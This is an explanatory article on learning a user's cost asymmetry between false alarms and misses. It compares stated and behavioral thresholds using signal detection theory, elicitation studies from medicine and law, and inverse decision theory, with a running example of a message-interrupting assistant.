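# Learning a user's loss function when stated and behavioral asymmetries disagree

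## What is a cost asymmetry, and what does it mean for two of them to disagree?

Anyone who has to act under uncertainty can err by acting when there is no need or by holding back when there is. These two errors are seldom equally bad, and a cost asymmetry is the difference in how bad they are. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast is a nuisance, but one that fails to go off during a fire can lead to deaths. People show their views about such differences both in what they say and in what they do.

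Software that acts for a person needs to know which kind of error she considers worse, and by how much. An assistant that screens messages or plans journeys will make errors in both directions, and reducing one kind usually produces more of the other. Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want, chiefly from their answers to questions and from their choices. The same person's answers and choices can point to different cost asymmetries.

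### Four outcomes and one number

Psychologists who study decisions on ambiguous evidence use signal detection theory, which sorts every yes-or-no decision into one of four outcomes. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) calls responding to something that is there a correct detection, and responding to something that is not there a false alarm. Failing to respond to something that is there is a missed detection, or miss, and not responding when nothing is there is a correct rejection. A loss function assigns a cost to each outcome.

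Suppose an assistant watches a user's incoming messages while she works. For each message, it must either interrupt her or leave the message for later. Say that an interruption costs her 1 unit whatever the message contains, and that leaving an urgent message for later costs her 10 units.

| | Message is urgent | Message is not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stops her work | Correct detection: 1 | False alarm: 1 |
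| Assistant leaves her alone | Miss: 10 | Correct rejection: 0 |

The table's four numbers reduce to one that matters for the decision. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that multiplying every entry by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to every entry, doesn't change the optimal decision. Subtracting a constant from a single column doesn't change it either, because the assistant's action doesn't affect which column the message belongs to. Taking 1 off the urgent column leaves a miss at 9, a false alarm at 1, and the two correct outcomes at 0. The cost ratio r, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, is therefore 9. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove the general result in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that any table in which the right decision has a lower cost than the wrong one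 in each column is equivalent to one with a single free parameter.

The rule for acting follows in a few lines. Let p be the probability that the message is urgent, and count costs in false alarms, so that a miss costs r. Stopping her is an error with probability 1 − p, for an expected cost of 1 − p. Leaving her alone is an error with probability p, for an expected cost of p × r. Stopping her is at least as good when p × r ≥ 1 − p, which rearranges to

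p ≥ c, where c = 1/(1 + r).

With r = 9, the threshold c is 0.10. Inverting the formula gives r = (1 − c)/c, which converts any threshold into a cost ratio. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.50, and a lower threshold means misses are the worse error. So it can be right to act on a possibility that is probably false. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

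Nearly the same formula appears in evolutionary psychology and medicine. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) analyzes a model in which a walker sees the grass move and can either cross it or make a detour. The detour costs the same whether or not there is a snake, just as the interruption does above, and the walker should take it once the probability of a snake passes a critical value that depends only on relative costs. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) proposes asking a physician to rate from 0 to 100 how much she would regret failing to give a necessary treatment, and how much she would regret giving an unnecessary one. If her ratings are 60 and 30, the ratio is 2, so she should treat when the probability of disease is at least 33%.

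The meaning of a stated ratio depends on the baseline from which each cost is measured. "Delay is ten times as bad as an interruption" and "a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm" describe the same table. The 10 is the full cost of delaying an urgent message, and the 9 is that cost minus the interruption that delivering it would have caused her. Elkan warns that people can easily use different baselines for different entries, and he finds this mistake in a published table of costs for bank loans. Confusing 10 with 9 hardly matters, since the threshold only moves from 0.10 to 0.09. But if delay is only twice as bad as an interruption, the true cost ratio is 1 and the threshold is 0.50, while using 2 as the ratio gives 0.33.

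### Two thresholds for one person

Suppose the assistant asks the user, and she says that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. That is her stated asymmetry, and it puts the threshold at 0.10. But on days when the assistant is off and she handles her own messages, she interrupts her work only when a message is at least 40% likely to be urgent. A threshold of 0.40 would be optimal for someone with a cost ratio of 1.5, so that ratio is her behavioral asymmetry. (Estimating it from a record of her choices is a separate problem.) A miss is the worse error under both asymmetries, but they differ on how much worse. If she had waited for a probability of 60%, the implied ratio would have been about 0.67, which would make a false alarm the worse error and contradict her stated ranking.

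For most messages, the two thresholds may lead to the same action. If a message has a 5% chance of being urgent, the assistant leaves her alone under either threshold, and at 60% it interrupts her under either. The choice of threshold changes what the assistant does only between 10% and 40%, the disagreement region. If every message were clearly urgent or clearly trivial, the assistant could serve her perfectly without knowing which ratio was hers.

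Suppose a message is 25% likely to be urgent. The assistant should stop her according to her stated ratio, but not according to her behavioral ratio. The regret of an action is its extra expected cost compared with the best action under a given loss function. (Tsalatsanis and colleagues use the word for what a decision maker feels once she learns the outcome, but regret in this sense can be computed beforehand.) The arithmetic is simplest if the two error costs add up to 1, so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. If p is the probability that the message is urgent, stopping her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c and leaving her alone has an expected cost of p × (1 − c). The second minus the first is p − c, so the threshold for stopping her is c, and the regret of the wrong action is the distance between p and c. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*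 (Sharma, 2026) uses this result as the starting point for designing training losses.

For a message at 25%, under the stated threshold of 10%, leaving her alone costs 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 and stopping her costs 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075, so the regret of leaving her alone is 0.15. Under the behavioral threshold of 40%, stopping her costs 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 and leaving her alone costs 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, so the regret of stopping her is also 0.15. The two regrets are equal because 25% is halfway between 10% and 40%. For a message at 12%, the stated threshold favors stopping her by only 0.02, while the behavioral threshold favors leaving her alone by 0.28.

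The tie depends on the choice of scale, so it doesn't show that the two mistakes are equally harmful. If a false alarm costs 1 unit under both loss functions, the regret at 25% is 1.5 units for ignoring her words and 0.375 for ignoring her habits. If instead a miss costs 1 unit under both, the figures are about 0.17 and 0.25, so ignoring her habits has the larger regret. Her decisions can't determine which scale is right, because multiplying all the costs in a table by a constant doesn't change any decision. Any claim that one kind of mistake about her preferences is worse than the other therefore needs a further assumption about units.

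### The same asymmetry for quantities

Many of an assistant's tasks call for a number instead of a yes or no, such as how long a drive will take or how much food to order. The estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose each unit of underestimation costs a and each unit of overestimation costs b. Raising the estimate by one small unit reduces the cost by a if the true value lies above it and increases the cost by b if the true value lies below. The expected cost is lowest where these two effects balance, which is where the probability that the true value lies below the estimate equals a/(a + b). The best estimate is therefore a quantile, the value below which a given share of outcomes fall. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) traces this result to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

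Suppose someone says that a minute of lateness is 5 times as bad as a minute of earliness. Underestimating the drive makes her late, so a = 5 and b = 1, and she should plan for the 83rd percentile of travel time, which would make her late on about one trip in six. If her actual departure times make her late on one trip in three, she is planning for the 67th percentile, which fits a ratio of 2. A worked example in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) also uses that ratio. An assistant that sets her departure time has to pick a point between the two percentiles.

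The quantity rule is the threshold rule applied minute by minute. She should allow one more minute as long as the chance of needing it is at least c, so she should stop at the 1 − c quantile of the time needed. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) makes this connection for users of weather and energy forecasts, whose ratio of costs to losses determines the quantile they need.

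| Cost ratio | Act when the probability is at least | Plan for this percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50th |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 60th |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67th |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83rd |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90th |
| 19 | 0.05 | 95th |

The US Federal Highway Administration recommends measuring a road's reliability by the 90th or 95th percentile of travel time, reasoning that the public cares much more about late arrivals than early ones. Planning trips by those percentiles would suit people who consider a minute late 9 or 19 times as bad as a minute early, respectively, but the agency offers them to describe delays, not to estimate how anyone weighs lateness against earliness.

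All of this assumes that costs grow in proportion to the error. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* also considers travelers for whom each extra minute of lateness is worse than the one before, and the simple quantile rule fails for them. Gneiting shows that if costs rise with the square of the error, the best estimate is an expectile, which is related to the quantile but also depends on how large the errors are.

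### Stated and revealed preference

In economics, a stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, and a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from her choices, assuming that she chose what she preferred. The stated and behavioral asymmetries apply these two ideas to the costs of errors. She has expressed only the stated asymmetry, while the behavioral one is a hypothesis that would explain her choices.

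Laidlaw and Russell describe weaknesses in both stated preferences and observed choices. Questions about abstract comparisons are hard to answer well, and people may judge a described risk differently from one they have experienced. Observing choices avoids these problems, but people often make systematically poor decisions, and someone pursuing one goal badly can look just like someone pursuing a different goal well.

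A system can use both sources without conflict if each supplies different information. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes one such system, LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read email and decided whether to offer help with scheduling. Users stated the costs by entering values for the four outcomes or by setting the thresholds directly. The program watched them work to learn how likely a message was to call for scheduling and how long to wait before offering help. A system that also infers costs from behavior can end up with two thresholds for the same decision.

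### Why the assistant has to choose

Any rule the assistant follows implies a cost ratio. Leaving the user alone at 25% matches her behavioral threshold, whatever the designer intended. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms, which aim for accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.50, so a designer who never mentions error costs has still picked a ratio. For this user, 0.50 is worse than either candidate, because the assistant would leave her alone for a message at 45%, which is above both her stated and her behavioral thresholds. A compromise threshold between 0.10 and 0.40 also implies a cost ratio that the designer would have to justify.

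Gneiting argues that there is no definite "best" forecast until someone names the loss function or the quantile to be forecast. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error than one who knew the process generating the prices and forecast its mean. Likewise, an assistant that tells a user how long her drive will take has already made some assumption about how bad it would be for her to be late.

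Asking the user about the message helps, but it doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. Horvitz treats a question to the user as a third action with its own costs, which gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. Similarly, for doctors who can order a test, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability below which they should withhold treatment without testing and another above which they should treat without testing. These thresholds also depend on the costs of errors. Suppose a discreet question costs the user 0.3 of a false alarm and always gets the right answer. By her stated ratio, the assistant should ask whenever the message is between about 3% and 70% likely to be urgent; by her behavioral ratio, between 20% and 70%. The assistant should now ask about the message at 25% under either ratio. But for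 messages between 3% and 20%, it should ask by her stated ratio and stay silent by her behavioral one.

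## How do you ask someone which error is worse, and what does the answer mean?

An assistant can ask for a stated asymmetry in several ways. It can have the user rate how bad each error is, name the probability at which she would want an interruption, or say how many false alarms equal one miss. It can also have her weigh a list of harms, or choose between systems that make different mixes of errors. Since any threshold converts into a cost ratio, someone who had a settled ratio and understood every question would give the same one each time. In practice, the ratios can differ by a factor of ten or more.

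### Ratings, thresholds and exchange rates

Ratings are easy to collect, and dividing one error's rating by the other's gives a ratio, as in the regret method of Tsalatsanis and colleagues. But the ratio is meaningful only if zero on the scale means no harm. A scale from 1 to 10 also limits the ratio to at most 10, so nobody can express a threshold below about 9%.

Someone asked to name a threshold has to combine all the harms in her head. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, describe an earlier study by Basinga and colleagues, in which physicians in Rwanda considered patients who might have tuberculosis despite a negative sputum test. The physicians' intuitive threshold for treatment was a 52.5% probability of disease, while published data on the harms implied 2.8%. Their threshold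 implies that leaving a sick patient untreated is about 0.9 times as bad as treating a healthy one. Yet when Moreira and colleagues had physicians in Rwanda and three other countries rate the two errors, leaving a sick patient untreated scored 10 and treating a healthy one scored 4.5. The samples differed, so this doesn't prove that the question reversed anyone's ranking, but it suggests caution about a threshold named on the spot.

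The most direct question is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues recommend this question in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) and cite two estimates of the ratio for auditors predicting bankruptcies. One is about 35, and the other is between 10 and 50. At a ratio of 10, an auditor should predict bankruptcy when its probability is above about 9%, and at a ratio of 50, when it is above about 2%.

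Lombardo and colleagues suggest asking people who can't name a number to rank a few extreme systems. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 customers are about to leave, and a manager wants to know whom to contact. She thinks contacting everyone, with 950 false alarms, is worse than using a system that misclassifies 60% of each group, with 570 false alarms and 30 misses. She therefore considers 30 misses less bad than 380 false alarms, so for her a miss is less than 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm. She also prefers 570 false alarms and no misses to contacting nobody, which would mean 50 misses, so she considers a miss more than 11.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

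Much of that apparent precision comes from the choice of 60%. If the imperfect systems were wrong 50% of the time, the same two preferences would allow any ratio from 9.5 to 19. At 75%, which is still within the range that Lombardo and colleagues recommend, no ratio could satisfy both. Asking for bounds is still sensible. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends getting them from experts in the field where a model will operate, instead of letting the model's scores determine the ratio implicitly.

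### Building the ratio from its parts

In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked groups of postgraduate students with healthcare experience to list all the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act. After a discussion, each student divided 100 points among the harms. The share of points given to the harms of needless action is the action threshold, just as the threshold is c when a false alarm has a loss of c and the losses from the two errors add up to 1.

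Four groups considered when to give a longer and potentially more toxic treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, and their thresholds ranged from 50% to 61%. The group at 61% repeated the weighing and moved to 52%. Two other groups considered when to switch HIV patients to second-line drugs. One listed four harms of switching needlessly and seven of failing to switch, and its threshold was 24%. The other listed seven and six, and its threshold was 46%, or 42% after a second weighing. Two groups are too few to show that the length of the lists determined how they assigned points. But if people spread points fairly evenly over a list, their threshold will depend on how finely the group divided the harms.

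### Choosing between error rates

Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, ask people to compare classifiers rather than give numbers. In their method, metric elicitation, a person sees how often each of two classifiers makes each kind of error and says which she prefers. They use comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they judge quality in absolute terms.

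The method starts with a model that assigns each case a probability, and varies the threshold for acting to produce a series of classifiers. Someone with a fixed cost ratio has one favorite in this series, and likes the others less the further their thresholds are from the favorite's. The algorithm takes five evenly spaced classifiers and has her compare each one with its neighbor. Her four answers show which half of the range contains her favorite, and the algorithm repeats the process on that half. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no algorithm can improve on that rate. They also allow for wrong answers when two classifiers are within a small margin of each other by her standards. These answers add a term to the error bound that grows with the square root of that margin.

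These guarantees assume that she has a fixed cost ratio and can read a table of error rates. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tried the method on ten people, who chose between systems for diagnosing cancer from charts of results per 100 patients. The search stopped once it had narrowed the threshold to a range smaller than 0.05, which takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons. The resulting thresholds ran from 3% to 36%, equivalent to cost ratios from about 31 down to 1.8. Each person then chose between 15 more random pairs, and for nine of the ten people, the elicited ratio predicted at least 87% of these choices. But there was no baseline, and many different ratios predict the same choice when one system is much better than the other.

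In interviews afterwards, all ten participants could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing systems was easier than putting a number on how bad each error was. An assistant should probably trust a user's ranking of two errors more than the user's estimate that one is "nine times" worse.

### Four ratios from the same physicians

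Sreeramareddy and colleagues interviewed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about the same decision as in Rwanda, whether to treat suspected tuberculosis after a negative sputum test. A miss means leaving a sick patient untreated, and a false alarm means treating someone who doesn't have the disease. The physicians rated both errors and also estimated how often the disease and the drugs cause death or illness. Together with published data, their answers give four versions of the cost ratio.

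| Basis for the ratio | Median cost ratio | Threshold for treating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings of the two errors | 3 | 25% |
| Published rates of death and illness | 16 | 5.9% |
| Physicians' own estimates of death and illness | 33 | 2.9% |
| Physicians' own estimates, weighted by regret | 48 | 2.0% |

The interviewers didn't observe any prescriptions, so none of these figures comes from behavior. Someone who mistook the last row for a record of treatment decisions would think the physicians' words and actions disagreed for every patient between 2% and 25%.

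Each calculated ratio divides the harm of untreated tuberculosis by the harm of the drugs. Harm here is the chance of death plus the chance of illness, with illness weighted by how much health it takes away. The median physician put the risk of death from untreated tuberculosis at 65% and the risk of illness at 20%, with a weight of 25%, for a total harm of 70%. For the drugs, the median physician put the risk of death at 0.7% and the risk of illness at 1.5%, with a weight of 60%, for a total of 1.6%. Dividing 70 by 1.6 gives about 44, although the median of the physicians' individual ratios was 33.

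Sreeramareddy and colleagues emphasize that the physicians overestimated deaths from treatment about eightfold (the published rate is 0.09%). But that mistake alone would have pushed their ratio below the 16 calculated from published data. Their ratio was 33 because they put the risk of illness from treatment at 1.5%, compared with 5.8% in the literature. The difference between the ratios therefore reflects beliefs about drugs, and better information could remove it without changing anyone's values. Regret had little effect because the physicians felt it for both errors, giving a death from withholding treatment a weight of 4 and a death from needless treatment a weight of 3.

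The difference between 3 and 33 is harder to interpret. The physicians' median ratings were 9 for a miss and 3 for a false alarm, on a scale from 1 to 10. They could go above 10, but Sreeramareddy and colleagues still consider a ceiling effect likely. Some physicians in Bangladesh rated one of the errors zero, which doesn't give a usable ratio. The calculation counts only death and illness, while a physician may have other harms in mind. Jacobs and colleagues note that calculations limited to measurable harms have failed to match what physicians do. The survey doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the scale, from the missing harms, or from physicians not using their own estimates when they rated the errors.

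### A threshold that is really a range

Criminal courts state their threshold in words, as proof "beyond reasonable doubt." *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson) uses two methods to turn the phrase into numbers. In direct rating, people give a single percentage. In the membership function method, they judge how well the phrase fits each of many probabilities, which gives a peak and a spread. For one juror, 90% might fit perfectly, 70% might fit to some degree, and 50% might not fit at all. Researchers can also use decision theory to calculate a threshold from how people value the possible outcomes of a trial.

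When all three methods were used to measure how people interpreted reasonable doubt, the values differed significantly and were uncorrelated, so someone with a strict standard by one method was no more likely to have a strict standard by another. Three noisy measurements of the same number should correlate at least a little, so the methods may be measuring different things. Yet all three predicted verdicts equally well. In a further experiment, a judge's instructions changed the direct ratings but had no significant effect on the other two measures. In *Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof*, however, the membership function predicted verdicts in a hypothetical burglary case better than direct rating did.

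According to Dhami and colleagues, earlier work found that one person can interpret "beyond a reasonable doubt" as anything from around 50% to over 90% certainty. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad, while 90% implies that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. *Beyond a reasonable doubt* (2026), which surveyed 220 lay people, also found that people's concept of it is vague. If a juror with such a wide range convicts at 70%, her behavior is consistent with her words, and any apparent conflict would arise because the form let her give only one number.

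### Ratios of errors and ratios of costs

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Scurich (2012), in *The dynamics of reasonable doubt*, takes this to mean that ten wrongful acquittals are as bad as one wrongful conviction. A miss is then a tenth as bad as a false alarm, so r = 0.1 and jurors should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.91. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that this threshold can lead to any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on how many defendants are guilty. Many legal writers have assumed that the ratio would be about ten to one.

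Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases and applies the 0.91 threshold perfectly. In 900 of them, the evidence makes guilt 95% likely, so the court convicts, and 45 of those defendants are innocent. In the other 100, guilt is 30% likely, so the court acquits, and 30 of those defendants are guilty. The court makes more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, even though it considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad. If the numbers of strong and weak cases were swapped, the same court with the same values would make 5 wrongful convictions and 270 wrongful acquittals, or 54 wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction.

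Aiming for ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction would make the original court worse off by its own standards. It would have to acquit about 290 of the 900 defendants with strong evidence against them, although nothing distinguishes them from the 610 it convicts. That would produce about 305 wrongful acquittals and 30.5 wrongful convictions. If a wrongful acquittal counts as 1 and a wrongful conviction as 10, the total loss would rise from 480 to about 610.

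The cost ratio describes a trade between errors only at the threshold, where a case has probability c of needing action. Acting on such a case prevents a miss with probability c and causes a false alarm with probability 1 − c, so on average there are (1 − c)/c false alarms for each miss prevented, which is r. To elicit the cost ratio, one can therefore ask "How many extra false alarms would you accept to prevent one more miss?" The answer to "How many false alarms should there be for each miss?" depends on which cases happen to come up, because it concerns totals.

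### Mistakes to prevent and mistakes to fix

The timing of the question can also matter. In the first experiment of *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice* (Rude and Shaddy, 2024), some of the 296 participants read that a planned policy would punish 10 people who didn't deserve it and fail to punish 10 who did, and that only one of these mistakes could be prevented. Others read that both mistakes had already happened and only one could be fixed. Further groups answered the same questions about a policy that gave rewards. The table shows the share of participants who chose to address the misses, meaning deserved punishments or rewards that people didn't receive.

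| Policy | Punishment: prevent | Punishment: fix | Reward: prevent | Reward: fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 60% | 29% | 54% | 82% |
| Pay, car insurance and water use | 53% | 13% | 43% | 86% |
| Affirmative action | 25% | 14% | 60% | 72% |
| Pay only | 50% | 9% | 48% | 89% |
| Water use only | 55% | 14% | 57% | 83% |

Before any errors had happened, people were often split almost evenly over which kind to prevent. Afterwards, most wanted to help whoever had been wronged, whether by an undeserved punishment or a missing reward. Rude and Shaddy suggest that these people are easier to picture. Answers also depended on how the policy was described. When affirmative action was described as a reward for underrepresented groups, 60% wanted to prevent misses, but only 25% did when it was described as a punishment for overrepresented groups.

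These percentages show how many people put one error first, not how much worse they think it is. But a supplementary experiment that measured exchange rates found the same pattern, and so did one in which each person answered both the prevention and fixing questions. This doesn't necessarily make people inconsistent, because preventing a mistake and repairing it are different acts, and Rude and Shaddy don't claim that people should value them equally.

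It's unclear how far the pattern extends to assistants. When a water-metering program only collected data, without punishing or rewarding anyone, 48% or 49% of people chose misses as the error to prevent and 58% or 59% chose them as the error to fix, and neither difference was statistically significant. Deciding when to interrupt someone is more like metering than punishment. A filter that blocks senders is closer to the insurance example, and its users might ask for strictness during setup but later care mostly about the legitimate senders it blocked.

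### When a better question removes the conflict

Take the user whose stated ratio of 9 implies a threshold of 0.10, but who interrupts her own work only at 0.40. She may have said that she would put up with nine false alarms for every miss. Suppose that in a typical month she gets 90 messages that are each 50% likely to be urgent and 100 that are each 5% likely. With her threshold of 0.40, she stops for the 90 and leaves the 100, which results in 45 false alarms and 5 misses. Her statement would then describe her habits accurately, and the conflict would have appeared only because the assistant treated a ratio of error counts as a ratio of losses.

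The assistant could ask about a choice inside the disagreement region instead: "Out of four messages like this one, one will be urgent. Should I interrupt you for all four or for none?" If she chooses all four, she is accepting three false alarms to prevent one miss, so her ratio is at least 3. If she chooses none, it is at most 3, and the 9 was not her cost ratio. Because she is comparing the full outcomes of both options, she can't use one baseline for the miss and another for the false alarm. She also doesn't have to put a number on either error, which the ten people in Ali and colleagues' study found hard.

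If her answer depends on the week or she is unsure, the assistant should record a range, and a habit that falls inside it isn't evidence of a conflict. The assistant should also compare judgments made at the same stage, either before or after a mistake. If she complains about an interruption that has already happened, she is judging a mistake to fix, which may not contradict what she said about mistakes to prevent. But if she says in advance that she wants all four interruptions and still lets messages at 25% wait when she handles them herself, the wording of the question can't explain the difference.

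## How can a cost asymmetry be inferred from behavior?

When the user handles her own messages, she interrupts her work for some and leaves others for later. To compare these choices with what she says, the assistant has to find the cost ratio that would make them optimal. Inverse decision theory, which comes from medicine, does this for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell worked out how many decisions it needs and what it has to assume about the person making them.

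### Finding where her choices switch

For each message, the assistant needs to know whether she stopped for it and how likely it was to be urgent, given what she could see. If she minimizes expected cost, she stops whenever that probability is at least c. So if the assistant orders her messages from least to most likely to be urgent, her choices should switch once, at c, from leaving messages to stopping for them.

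Suppose she leaves messages with probabilities of 5%, 20% and 35%, and stops for messages at 45% and 70%. Her threshold c must be above the probability of every message she leaves and no higher than that of any message she stops for. So c is between 35% and 45%, and her cost ratio is between about 1.2 and 1.9. Every value in that range fits her choices equally well. Only the messages at 35% and 45% determine the range.

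More decisions narrow the gap. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate will be close enough to c if the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

Here ε is the largest error in c that the assistant will accept, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. The density p_c describes how many of her messages fall near the threshold. On each side of c, the share of messages within ε of c must be at least p_c × ε. If her messages are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, p_c is 1, and the assistant needs 74 decisions to get within 0.05 of c with 95% confidence. If only 5% of them are spread this way and the rest are plainly urgent or plainly trivial, p_c is 0.05 and it needs about 1,480.

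The estimate is within ε of c if the record includes at least one message from the strip just above the threshold and one from the strip just below, because the switch must lie between them. Each message lands in a given strip with probability at least p_c × ε, so the chance that none of the m messages does is at most e^(−m × p_c × ε). The formula makes m large enough to keep that chance to at most δ/2 for each strip. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better in general, except by a constant factor, so the number of decisions needed is of order 1/(p_c ε).

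### Why obvious decisions are uninformative

If the user knew for certain which messages were urgent, she would stop for only those, whether she considered a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm or a hundredth as bad. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveler who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine her after a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision is compatible with any view about liberty and public health. If she has symptoms but no test result, people with different views may decide differently. In the formula, certainty makes p_c zero, and by the theorem's counterpart for this case, no amount of data can determine c.

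A decision at probability p shows only whether the user's threshold c is above or below p, so the most informative decisions are those where p is close to where c might be. These need not be near 50%. For someone with a cost ratio of 99, the threshold is 1%, so the most informative messages are those with about a 1% chance of mattering.

To tell whether this user acts on a threshold of 0.10 or 0.40, the assistant needs messages from the disagreement region between the two. If her inbox has few such messages, her behavioral asymmetry is hard to estimate, but the assistant will also rarely need the estimate.

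She may have more than one threshold. Laidlaw and Russell extend the method to costs that depend on some attribute of the case, by splitting the decisions into groups and estimating c in each. They propose it as a test of fairness, such as whether an emergency doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance. An assistant could use it to separate messages from family and from work. If she stops for family at 20% and for work at 60%, pooling the two groups could produce a threshold of about 40%, which describes neither.

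### People who don't use all the evidence

So far, we have assumed that the user makes the best possible use of all the information available to her. Laidlaw and Russell relax this assumption by supposing that she chooses the best rule for her costs from a limited set of rules. For example, a hurried doctor might consider only blood pressure and heart rate, and a hurried user might look only at who sent a message.

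If the assistant knows which rules she considers, it needs no more decisions than before to recover c, but it must use a different probability. Suppose a message is 60% likely to be urgent given its text, but only 25% of messages from that sender are urgent. If she leaves it, an assistant using the 60% would conclude that c is above 0.60. But if she looks only at senders, her choice implies only that c is above 0.25. The method requires that raising c only ever changes the best available rule's decisions from acting to not acting. This holds when she considers all the rules based on particular pieces of information, and no others.

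The problem is harder when the assistant doesn't know what she ignores. She may read only the sender's name, or the subject line too. The assistant then has to search for a rule set and a value of c that together reproduce all her decisions, but two such pairs can fit the same decisions with different values of c. To exclude this possibility, Laidlaw and Russell assume that her true rule set belongs to a known family of sets, and they add a smoothness condition that they admit isn't very intuitive. The condition concerns the share of messages on which the rule she follows disagrees with its closest imitation from another set in the family. It limits how quickly that share can grow as c moves away from her true value. Without such a condition, c is sometimes impossible to recover.

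Inferring the asymmetry also takes more data when we don't know what she ignores. The number of decisions in the guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The number also grows with the variety of rules she might be using.

Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming only that her decisions are nearly optimal isn't enough to identify c. In the running example, suppose that 5% of her messages have probabilities spread evenly between 10% and 40%, and that her true threshold is 0.10 but she waits for 40%. If the error costs add up to 1, her average regret is 0.15 on those messages, but only 0.0075 per message over the whole inbox. An assistant that assumed her average cost was within 0.01 of the best possible couldn't determine whether her threshold was 0.10 or 0.40.

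### Allowing for noise

Real records rarely have one clean switch. Here are ten invented decisions by the user, in order of probability.

| Chance the message is urgent | Did she stop work? |
|---|---|
| 5% | No |
| 15% | No |
| 25% | No |
| 30% | Yes |
| 35% | No |
| 45% | Yes |
| 50% | No |
| 55% | Yes |
| 65% | Yes |
| 75% | Yes |

No threshold fits all ten. The best ones get two decisions wrong, and they lie in three separate ranges: 25% to 30%, 35% to 45%, and 50% to 55%. A common solution is to assume that she is more likely to make the better choice the more it matters. With error costs that add up to 1, the advantage of stopping over leaving is p − c, so a natural model is

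probability of stopping = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − c))).

This is a logistic curve, where k measures how consistent she is. At p = c she is equally likely to stop or leave. As k grows, the curve approaches the sharp switch of the noiseless case, and if k is zero she is equally likely to do either, whatever p is.

The usual way to fit the curve is to choose the c and k that make the observed decisions most probable. For these ten decisions, c is 0.40 and k is about 10. The odd decisions to stop at 30% and wait at 50% shift the estimate of c in opposite directions and cancel out. On the fitted curve, she stops for about 27% of messages at 30% and about 73% at 50%.

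Ten decisions are too few to pin down c, though. By a likelihood-ratio test at the 95% level, they are compatible with any c from about 0.11 to 0.69, or any cost ratio from about 8 down to 0.45. Her stated threshold of 0.10 is only just outside that range, and because the range includes cost ratios below 1, the assistant can't be confident that she treats a miss as the worse error. With 100 decisions in the same pattern, the range would be about 0.35 to 0.45. An assistant should therefore keep track of the range as well as the estimate, especially before it tells a user that her behavior contradicts what she said.

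Laidlaw and Russell object that such models treat mistakes as random, while people often err systematically. If the user ignores everything but the sender, her choices may look inconsistent under the logistic curve, and the estimate of c may still be wrong.

### Thresholds from medical practice

Medical researchers were deriving treatment thresholds from doctors' decisions by the 1980s. A clinician who withholds treatment at one probability of disease and gives it at a higher one has a threshold somewhere between the two. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (Young, Eisenberg and colleagues, 1986) proposed using the midpoint of each clinician's range, so that researchers could compare groups with ordinary statistical tests.

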